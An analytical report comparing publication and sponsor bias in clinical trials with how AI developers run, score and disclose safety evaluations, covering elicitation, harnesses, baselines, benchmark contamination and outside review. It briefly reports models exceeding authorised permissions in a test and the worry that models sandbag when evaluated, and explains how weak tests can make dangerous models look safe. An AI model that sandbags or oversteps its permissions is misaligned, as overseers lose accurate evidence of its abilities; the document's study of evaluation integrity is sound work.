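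Lack of time is a bad excuse for not publishing trials that patients took risks for, but it matters for bias. A low reporting rate wastes evidence, but bias depends on which trials go missing. Suppose a busy university publishes two of the four trials in the earlier example, chosen at random. Its average will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but over many such choices it will average 0.225, the same as all four trials together. Suppose a company instead publishes three of the four and leaves out the one with no effect. Its average is 0.30, a third too high, even though it has the better reporting rate.

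So the audits don't rule out selective publication by companies. Oostrom's psychiatric data suggest it happens, since a strong result raised the chance of publication much more for sponsored drugs than for unsponsored ones. University researchers aren't neutral either, because a failed trial is dull to write up and may do little for a career. An audit that compared reporting rates for good and bad results, separately for each kind of sponsor, would be more useful than another ranking of sponsors.

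### Reporting laws and how regulators enforce them

In the United States, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors and some researchers to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of a trial's completion. This applies to most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, but not to the earliest human trials or to small feasibility studies of devices. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a compliance tracker run by Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, the requirement took practical effect only for trials with results due after January 2018.

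The FDA can begin with a private warning, then issue a public notice of noncompliance and impose a fine (McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's briefing). The maximum fine is $10,000 a day until the sponsor complies (RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). A year's delay could therefore cost $3.65 million, which would ruin many university research groups but is less than a day and a half of revenue from a drug that brings in $1 billion a year.

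In practice, sponsors have had little reason to fear being fined. By 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, and Turner and colleagues blamed its failure to do so on a lack of political will.

The agency has recently become more active. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. The FDA (2026) had found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", although some of the trials had public funding. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026). Two letters in a month are a small response to thousands of overdue trials, but they go further than reminders.

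Compliance seems better when the FDA asks for a particular study. Companies completed the work for nearly nine in ten drugs that the agency approved on the condition or promise of further research, and most of the results are public (RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026)).

The European Union imposes a similar duty. Its Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in 2022, gives sponsors a year from the end of a trial to post a summary of the results and a version for lay readers on a registry called CTIS. The European Medicines Agency runs the registry, but its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) explains that national authorities supervise the trials. Each country is therefore responsible for punishing sponsors who ignore the rule.

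Early compliance was poor. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner described a study he led of the first 234 trials whose results fell due. Sponsors reported results for 116 on time and 20 late, and posted no substantive results for the other 98. The team also found 47 documents presented as results that lacked the number of participants, some of the main results, or both. In May 2026 Bruckner was still asking when a national regulator would issue its first fine.

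Reporting looked much better by November, when less than 10% of due trials lacked results, according to an EMA figure cited by Bruckner (2026) in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*. It is unclear how much of this improvement is real. The EMA's figure may be more accurate than outsiders' estimates because the agency knows about deadline extensions that they may not see. But the figure may also count nearly empty documents as results, since regulators do not appear to check what sponsors upload. The EMA now sends sponsors automatic reminders, though Bruckner found no sign that it formally warns those who ignore them. It has also issued more detailed rules on reporting trials that ended early, which should make it harder to hide the results of a trial that a committee stopped for futility.

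These laws mainly deal with trials that would otherwise stay hidden, and with long delays. They do little about spin, because a company can post an accurate table in a registry and still publish an article that describes the result as a success. Doctors are more likely to read the article. The laws also came too late for the many older medicines whose trials had already finished.

Journals have some influence. Trial registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, as the leading journals began to require registration. Yet Turner and colleagues point out that many journals that claim to support the policy still publish trials that were registered late or not at all. The threat of rejection also has no effect on a company that doesn't want to publish. In that case, registration helps only because it leaves a public record that the trial existed.

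A stronger remedy is Registered Reports, a model in which reviewers judge the question and methods and the journal makes a preliminary decision to publish before the trial starts. Editors can't then turn an article down because the drug failed, and authors have less to gain from spin. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered this, but few were major medical journals. A sponsor could still withdraw the article after seeing the results.

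### Who has the right to publish

A company that runs a trial at 100 hospitals usually holds the only complete set of data. Its contracts with the hospitals commonly give it time to review any article before the doctors submit it, and some let it delay or restrict publication. Melander and colleagues thought the decision to publish the Swedish antidepressant trials had probably been "left entirely to the sponsor", because the doctors who treated the patients were mostly not academics with an interest in research.

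Even without a restrictive contract, a doctor in the heart-failure trial could do little alone. A hospital that enrolled 40 of the 4,000 patients has only 1% of the data, which would provide almost no evidence of whether the pill works. A contract that gave the lead academics the full data and an unconditional right to publish would be a real check on the company. Reporting laws are a weaker check, but a private agreement with a hospital doesn't release a sponsor from its duty to post results.

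The monitoring committee looks like a better candidate because it has seen results from every hospital and its members shouldn't have a stake in the product. It keeps results secret mainly because a leak could influence the trial, but that reason no longer applies once the trial has ended and the company knows the outcome. The other reasons are patients' privacy, which a summary table can protect, and the company's commercial interests.

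The committee's charter and any confidentiality agreements its members have signed determine what they may disclose. CTTI's advice on charters covers disclosure only once a trial is public, so under a charter that follows it, members who saw a drug fail would never be free to say so if the company never made the trial public.

A charter could instead let the members release their final report if the sponsor has posted no results within, say, a year of the trial's end. This would cost little and make it harder to hide a trial completely. It might also help against spin, since members who thought an article misleading could write to the journal with their own figures. The VIGOR committee had watched heart problems accumulate for months before readers saw an article that played them down.

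However, the committee often meets for the last time before the data are complete, so its report might differ from the final results even if the company reported them honestly. The company would also have little reason to accept such a clause unless a regulator insisted. And members who monitored one trial could reveal nothing about the other three.

Regulators can better address selection across trials because they receive the whole set when a company applies to sell a drug. The EMA already publishes clinical data from those applications, which lets outsiders make the comparisons that Turner and Melander needed paper files and inside access to make. This still leaves out trials that are never part of an application, including many that companies run after a drug is on sale.

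## What AI developers choose before a safety test is run

AI developers also test their own products. Before a company such as OpenAI or Google releases a model, its staff run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do dangerous things or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes a two-stage procedure. The developer first checks whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that could lead to severe harm, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

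Much like a drug trial's sponsor, an AI developer designs the test, usually pays for it, and profits if the model turns out to be safe enough to sell.

### A firewall for safety results

An AI developer could borrow medicine's safeguard by setting up an AI results firewall, which keeps safety results from staff who train the model or decide on its release until the planned tests are complete. A separate group would watch the results in the meantime, as a data monitoring committee does, and could raise the alarm if the model did something dangerous.

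The firewall would stop a developer from repeating a test until the model passed. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, and a model passes if it completes fewer than 50. A model with a true success rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can run five independent versions of the test and keep the lowest score, that chance rises to about half. The firewall would also stop managers from raising the threshold to 60 after seeing a score of 55.

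The Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practices includes one part of a firewall, internal assessors who are independent of the teams running the main tests. It describes no rule that keeps results from the people who train or release the model. For reviews of a developer's whole safety argument, it recommends something closer to the opposite, "iterative feedback cycles between reviewers and developers".

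Developers have a decent reason for working this way. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can repair a model as soon as a test reveals a problem, and few people would want the repair to wait. A firewall would suit the final round of tests before release better than earlier rounds.

A firewall that kept AI developers from seeing safety test results would hide less from them than a clinical trial's firewall hides from a sponsor. By the final round, developers have usually tested earlier versions of the model, and their staff may have been using it in their own work, so they can make a good guess at how it will score. Even without that knowledge, they would have made most of the choices that shape the score before there were any results to hide.

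### Which dangers, and which version of the model

The developer decides which risks to test for. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for two OpenAI models, has headings for biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement under threat assessment. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to also examine theft of the model or of users' data, unintended behaviour, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, since those can do harm without going on sale.

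Choosing which of a model's abilities to test is most like choosing the endpoint of a clinical trial. But a drug trial also records side effects that nobody predicted, because patients report feeling ill. A model's dangerous abilities produce no symptoms, so if nobody tests whether it can design a toxin, the results will contain no sign that it can, and an independent group monitoring those results won't detect the ability.

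The developer's choice of which model version to test matters just as much. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test on the finished product measures a mixture of ability and willingness. Suppose a model refuses 70% of hacking tasks and succeeds at 60% of those it attempts. It scores 18% (0.3 × 0.6), well below a threshold of 50%. A version without the refusal training might score 60%, roughly what a criminal could get by bypassing the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum says a version with limited safety training may help outside testers measure underlying abilities, but the developer decides whether to supply one.

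Both versions are worth testing, because one score shows what the model could do and the other shows how it behaves with its safeguards in place. The developer can mislead people by presenting the score with safeguards as a measure of what the model could do.

In medicine, this would be like testing one formulation of a pill and selling another. Regulators usually require a company that changes a pill to show that the new version behaves like the old one. AI developers can change a model, or the software around it, far more often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold.

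### What counts as safe

Many safety tests compare the model with a baseline, and choosing that baseline is like choosing the comparator in a trial. Suppose a developer asks untrained volunteers to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and 20% succeed with only a search engine, 35% with the company's previous model, and 40% with the new one.

| Baseline | Success with baseline | Apparent effect of the new model | *p*-value with 100 volunteers per group |
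|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 20% | 20 points | 0.002 |
| Previous model | 35% | 5 points | 0.47 |

If a significant increase counts as dangerous, the new model fails when compared with the search engine and passes when compared with its predecessor. The developer could defend either baseline. Someone planning an attack can already use the previous model, so the extra danger from releasing the new one may be small.

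Unlike a drug company, which gains from a weak comparator, an AI developer gains from a strong one because it makes the new model look less dangerous. The danger can also build up unnoticed, like the gradual loss of benefit across a series of non-inferiority trials. If each model adds 5 points to the volunteers' success rate and the developer compares it only with the previous model, four releases raise the rate by 20 points without any of them looking alarming.

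A weak baseline also helps when the developer wants to show an improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. The company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

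The drop from 48% to 0% is large and probably reflects a real change on those tasks. But OpenAI built the test, chose the baseline and already knew from a real incident what kind of failure to look for. Readers also need to know the number of runs to interpret the 0%. Zero failures in 50 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

A safety test's threshold has no natural value. Regulators can at least base a non-inferiority margin on the standard drug's known benefit. For a hacking test, the developer would need to know how much extra crime corresponds to a given number of successes out of 100. That link is much harder to measure, so the developer has more room to choose a convenient threshold.

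### How hard the testers try

Elicitation means using tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training to bring out what a model can do in a test. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.85ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
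|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 96% |

At a 50% threshold, the model passes the safety test if the plan allows four attempts and fails if it allows five. The developer can write either number into the plan months before the test, keep every result behind a firewall, and follow the plan exactly.

Real attempts are rarely fully independent, because some tasks are beyond a model however many attempts it makes. If a model succeeds 30% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, its average is 15% per attempt. Ten attempts at each task would then give at least one success on about 49% of tasks, rather than the 80% expected if every attempt at every task had a 15% chance of success. The developer therefore can't work out the ten-attempt score from the single-attempt score, and someone has to run the extra attempts.

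The appropriate number of attempts depends on the danger. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and can easily try again, so ten attempts, or a thousand, may be realistic. Someone following bad instructions for growing a pathogen might lose weeks on each failure and never learn which step was wrong, so a single-attempt score may be more accurate.

The software around the model can matter even more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls this software a harness. It determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only what it writes in its notes. The other, called a provider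 adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed.

The GPT-6 Astra figures below are its best scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The figures for the two later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
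| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A threshold anywhere between 71% and 97% would flag all three models with the adapter and none without it. The adapter also reduces GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Google's Gemini 4 Argon from about 20 points on the standard harness to 2.5 points.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter, and its best run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it. On the standard harness, its score depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed. It scored 17.5% on the low setting, 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 62.7% at the maximum, so a tester who tried only one or two settings could have badly underestimated it. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting.

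ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well each model does with the features its own developer provides. The adapter score is usually more important for a danger test, since a criminal has no reason to give up those features.

ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability, so developers want high scores, and OpenAI's announcement gave the 99.9% score. In a test for dangerous abilities, developers would prefer a low score, which the weaker harness would produce. The ARC scores show that an honest choice between two sensible setups can move a score by 30 points or more, though they don't show that any developer has chosen a weak setup to get a low score.

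Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during a test, is like dosing in a clinical trial. A developer that tests its model with poor tools resembles a company that gives a rival's drug at half strength. Doctors can often spot a bad dose because other research has established a good one, as it had for several antipsychotics. With a new model, nobody yet knows which test setup will bring out its full abilities, and the developer is usually the first to look for it.

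Unlike a pill, a model might also behave differently because it is being tested. It might sandbag, or perform below its real ability. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sandbagging among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that sandbags could get a falsely reassuring score even if its developer chose generous tools and many attempts.

### Benchmarks that are easy to improve on

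Instead of designing a test, a developer can use a published benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' general ability with their scores on benchmarks presented as measures of safety, and found that scores on many of them rose with ability. A developer that picks one of those benchmarks can expect its next model to look safer simply because the model is more capable.

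This closely resembles a drug company choosing a surrogate endpoint that it already knows its drug improves. The score may be accurate and the improvement real, but the result is little evidence of whether the model will do less harm. The correlations come from models that are now several generations old, so they may have changed, but the reason for checking them still applies.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026, four of whom worked in industry. Those in industry said that safety evaluations informed important decisions at their companies, but that they relied on internal testing, product usage records and user feedback for this rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another worried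 that the benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety.

If this is typical, the public sees scores from tests that companies don't trust much, while the tests they rely on stay private. It may not be typical, because Li and colleagues found their five participants through professional contacts and social media, and the participants' benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health, not hacking or biological weapons.

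The interviews also suggest a more innocent explanation for bad benchmarks, which is that safety is hard to score. One participant said clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed some uncertainty about the correct labels. Benchmarks also go out of date, and four of the five participants had not updated theirs since publication. One had planned to, but lost the incentive because he could not tell whether anyone was using his benchmark.

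The fifth participant gave each of his datasets an expiry date. He thought a question was valid only until its author shared it with anyone, because developers would soon absorb it into their training data.

That problem is worse when a developer pays for the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. It disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set of problems as a check.

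None of this shows that OpenAI's scores were false. The company now reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems, which nobody could do by memorising answers. But outsiders learned of the arrangement late and had to rely on a verbal promise.

A drug company can't study a trial's patients in advance and adjust its drug to work on them, but an AI developer that has the questions for a test of dangerous capabilities could train its model to refuse or fail those particular questions. This could happen unintentionally if the questions ended up in the training data. A firewall that covered only the results would not prevent this, because the developer would already have the questions. It would have to cover the test's contents as well.

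### Time and access for outside testers

Outside testers could make up for some of these choices, but the developer also influences what they can do. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually through private contracts. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and to give them only the minimum information necessary, to protect trade secrets and the model itself.

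Security is a concern, since a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards. But a tester with three days and a chat window will find less than one with two months, good tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The clinical equivalent is a trial too short or too small to reveal a side effect.

The Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests, from assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods. One form of confirmation is to rerun the tests with identical prompts and scoring. This can catch mistakes, but if the developer allowed four attempts where ten would have been realistic, the rerun will also allow four and come out below the threshold again.

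The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. But the developer's own test may be the only evidence of that distance. If the test is weak, a dangerous model could appear far from the threshold and so not receive the stronger assessment that would have exposed the mistake.

The Forum says reviewers who examine the methods can identify tests that are too difficult to reveal real risks, and that they are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. Early review would give them more influence over a test's design than a data monitoring committee has over a trial's comparator. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has already selected.

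AI safety tests have one advantage over drug trials, which is that they are easier to repeat. Repeating a drug trial takes years and thousands of patients, but once a model is on sale, anyone with enough money can test it again with better tools. However, those testers normally get the version with its safeguards on, and only after the developer has decided to release it.

### When a weak test gives the welcome answer

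The evidence on sponsor bias in drug trials applies only imperfectly to AI safety tests, because it is strongest for efficacy and weak for harms, which are what safety tests look for.

A careless efficacy trial usually hurts its sponsor, because errors and small samples hide a drug's benefit. The sponsor therefore has a commercial reason to run a large, careful trial.

The incentive is reversed in tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model can carry out a serious cyberattack on 3% of attempts. A hundred independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, but ten would have only a 26% chance. The smaller test costs less and is also more likely to give the developer the result it wants. Similarly, a developer shows that a safeguard works by having people try to break it and fail, so the safeguard will look stronger if those people are unskilled.

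The closest parallels in medicine are the search for side effects and the non-inferiority trial, in which sloppy work can make two drugs look alike. Neither provides a figure that would apply to AI, and the Cochrane ratio for efficacy results does not measure how often developers' safety tests are too lenient. The problem could be worse in AI, but this is inferred from incentives rather than measured.

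Developers can reply that they know their models best. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point when it says outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Developers also have good reasons to find dangers early, because fixing a model before release is cheaper than dealing with a disaster, a lawsuit or a ban afterwards, and their own staff would be among the people at risk from a dangerous model.

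A developer's expertise makes a strong test possible, but the developer must also want to run one. On ARC-AGI-3, features designed by the developer raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and an outsider without them would have badly underestimated the model.

The second part is more doubtful. A developer may want to know how dangerous its model is and still prefer a mild official test, because crossing the threshold tied to that test can mean expensive safeguards and a delayed release while competitors sell their own models. The split that Li and colleagues heard about, between private tests that inform decisions and public tests that reassure, would let a company satisfy both wishes.

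If a company advertises a model's abilities using a particular harness, number of attempts and amount of reasoning, its tests for dangerous abilities should use a setup at least as strong. This rule would make use of the developer's expertise, and the company could hardly call the setup unrealistic after using it to sell the model.

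## How AI developers score, select and disclose safety results

An AI results firewall ends after the final tests, and the developer sees every score. The developer still has to decide how to combine thousands of answers into one number, whether to repair the model and test it again, which results to publish and how to word the conclusion. Drug companies face much the same choices after unblinding.

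### Three scores from the same answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often ask it more than once and need a rule for combining the answers. Suppose a model gets a question right on five of six tries. Its score for a single try is 83%. If a tester picks four of the six tries at random, a rule that requires at least one correct answer gives 100%, because only one try was wrong. A rule that requires all four to be correct gives 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the wrong answer.

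In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied rules like these to 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to 18 models six times. From the answers, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, on at least one of 16 tries (four at each variant), and on all 16.

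| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five most consistent models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. A buyer who required at least 90% would accept three of the four models in the table if they were scored on a single try, all four if one right answer in 16 was enough, and only GPT-6.2 Astra if all 16 had to be right.

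If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

The gap is probably wider here than on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Individual human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but no one tested how consistently they would answer each question over 16 attempts.

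The same choice arises in safety tests, although none of these questions is about safety. A safeguard has to hold every time, because someone who wants harmful instructions can keep asking. A developer could truthfully report that its model refused 97% of harmful requests and leave out how many requests got through at least once in 16 tries. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would make its model look safest by counting only the tasks the model completed every time. If Kelly's questions had been hacking tasks, GPT-6 Luna could have scored 98.5% or 25.6%, depending on how the developer counted successes.

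Testers must also decide how to count a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. In a hacking test, counting refusals as failures would make a model look safer.

In this study, a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers. A rival's model checked the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. That check could not find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted, which would inflate a model's score. Still, two OpenAI models came top on a Google benchmark with a Google marker, so a developer's involvement doesn't always produce the result it would like.

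### Testing many versions and showing one

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has several finished versions to choose from. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, the published score will tend to be too high even when every test was fair.

The clearest evidence that developers do this comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, a member of the public types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

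The researchers found that developers could enter unreleased versions under false names and did not have to publish the scores. In the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate one for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private entries from academic laboratories.

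Two identical copies of one model, entered to test how much luck could matter, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It added that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

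LMArena is right about the noise, but a company that chooses its best score benefits from that noise. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, complained that LMArena's first public reply skipped this point. LMArena said in that reply that it published a score only for the version a company released. That prevents a company from advertising one version's score and selling another, but the company can still use the scores to choose which version to release.

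### What luck is worth

When several versions are equally good, each one's score is the same true score plus a random error, so the highest score tends to exceed the true one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average excess is 0.56 times the error's standard deviation (its typical size) for two versions, 1.54 times for ten and 2.25 times for fifty.

The margin of error on Singh's identical copies was about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The table's last column applies the same method to a hypothetical safety test. Each version gives harmful help on 10% of requests, and the developer tests each on a separate random set of 400 requests, so the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points.

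| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain in the best Arena score | Lowest rate of harmful help, when the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 10.0% |
| 2 | 6 points | 9.2% |
| 5 | 13 points | 8.3% |
| 10 | 17 points | 7.7% |
| 27 | 22 points | 7.0% |
| 50 | 25 points | 6.6% |

A developer with 27 identical versions could therefore expect to report that its model gave harmful help 7% of the time, about a third less often than it really did. The understatement would be smaller if every version were tested on the same requests, because some of the chance variation in their scores would be the same for all of them.

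The two sides disagree about how large the gain is on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues' paper says in one place that their simulation added about 100 points with 10 versions, and in another that it added about 50 points with 20. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points with 50 versions, once each has 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much its designers assumed the scores would vary. By the method above, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of 65, about six times the margin of luck in the experiment with identical copies.

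Luck alone probably adds tens of points at most, and less as votes accumulate. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could count the private versions but could not see their final scores. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, which is a reason to be careful with their interpretation. However, LMArena does not deny that companies tested many versions in private.

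The technical note makes a better point about versions that really differ. If one is better, a company should find and release it, and part of a benchmark's purpose is to help it do so. A drug company that hides a failed trial hides evidence about the drug it sells, as with the missing antidepressant trials, whereas a discarded version's bad score may be only weak evidence about the version on sale.

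A second test can separate real merit from luck. On the Arena, people keep voting after a model's release, and luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to the new ones. For companies that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena said it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A developer of a safety test could do the same by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting only its score on another. In the invented example, the chosen version's score would return to about 10%.

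### Repairing the model and testing it again

When a model fails a safety test, the developer normally trains it further and repeats the test. This is meant to make the model safer, but a higher second score can also mean that the model has only learned to pass that test.

Singh and colleagues measured this effect on a smaller scale by training versions of a model with a fixed budget, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on the leaderboard. When 70% of the examples came from the Arena, it won 49.9%. The added Arena data brought little improvement on other tasks.

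LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Many safety tests also use fixed questions and an AI judge, so the concern still applies to them. A developer that retrained its model on examples resembling the failed questions could double its score without making the model much safer outside the test.

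Kelly and colleagues guard against this by keeping 432 of their 544 questions secret. A developer that writes its own safety test can't keep the questions secret from itself, so after a repair it would need new ones, preferably from people who had not seen which answers the repair targeted.

### From the results to the published conclusion

Readers of a system card or risk report see the results the developer chose to include, in the developer's words. Only someone who has seen the rest can check them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this for parts of two risk reports by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Both parts concern the danger that AI will speed up AI research more than people can manage.

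METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. One weak point was a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that earlier research had found people poor at judging such things about their own work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version of the report with five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

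METR judged the next report more favorably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic stated in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

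The public sentence was a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess and would be hard to call false, but it left out the uncertainty. A reader would hardly have guessed that the figure might be 1.97. Researchers reporting drug trials can similarly present an uncertain result as settled.

METR's reviews are closer than anything on the Arena to the studies that compared trial protocols with published papers. But they cover only one section of one developer's reports, and that developer invited METR to review it. The reviews cannot show how often developers' conclusions go beyond their evidence, or whether Anthropic is better or worse than its rivals.

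The reviews also came late. METR published its comments on the August report on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models reviewed. The developer may be selling a newer model by the time an outside review appears.

### What outside assessors may publish

An outside assessor can correct a misleading system card only if it is allowed to publish its findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that readers usually can't tell from public information whether a developer has softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

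Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees, and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic cannot veto publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

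OpenAI described its terms for outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The closest clinical parallel is a drug company's contract with the hospitals that run its trial. Neither AI developer has claimed a right to suppress the findings altogether, but a redaction that removes the evidence and leaves only the conclusion can matter almost as much.

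METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up their own work. This is a respectable reason when the danger under study is that AI research is moving too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive counted.

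METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing. Readers usually get no such indication when a drug company leaves a trial unpublished.

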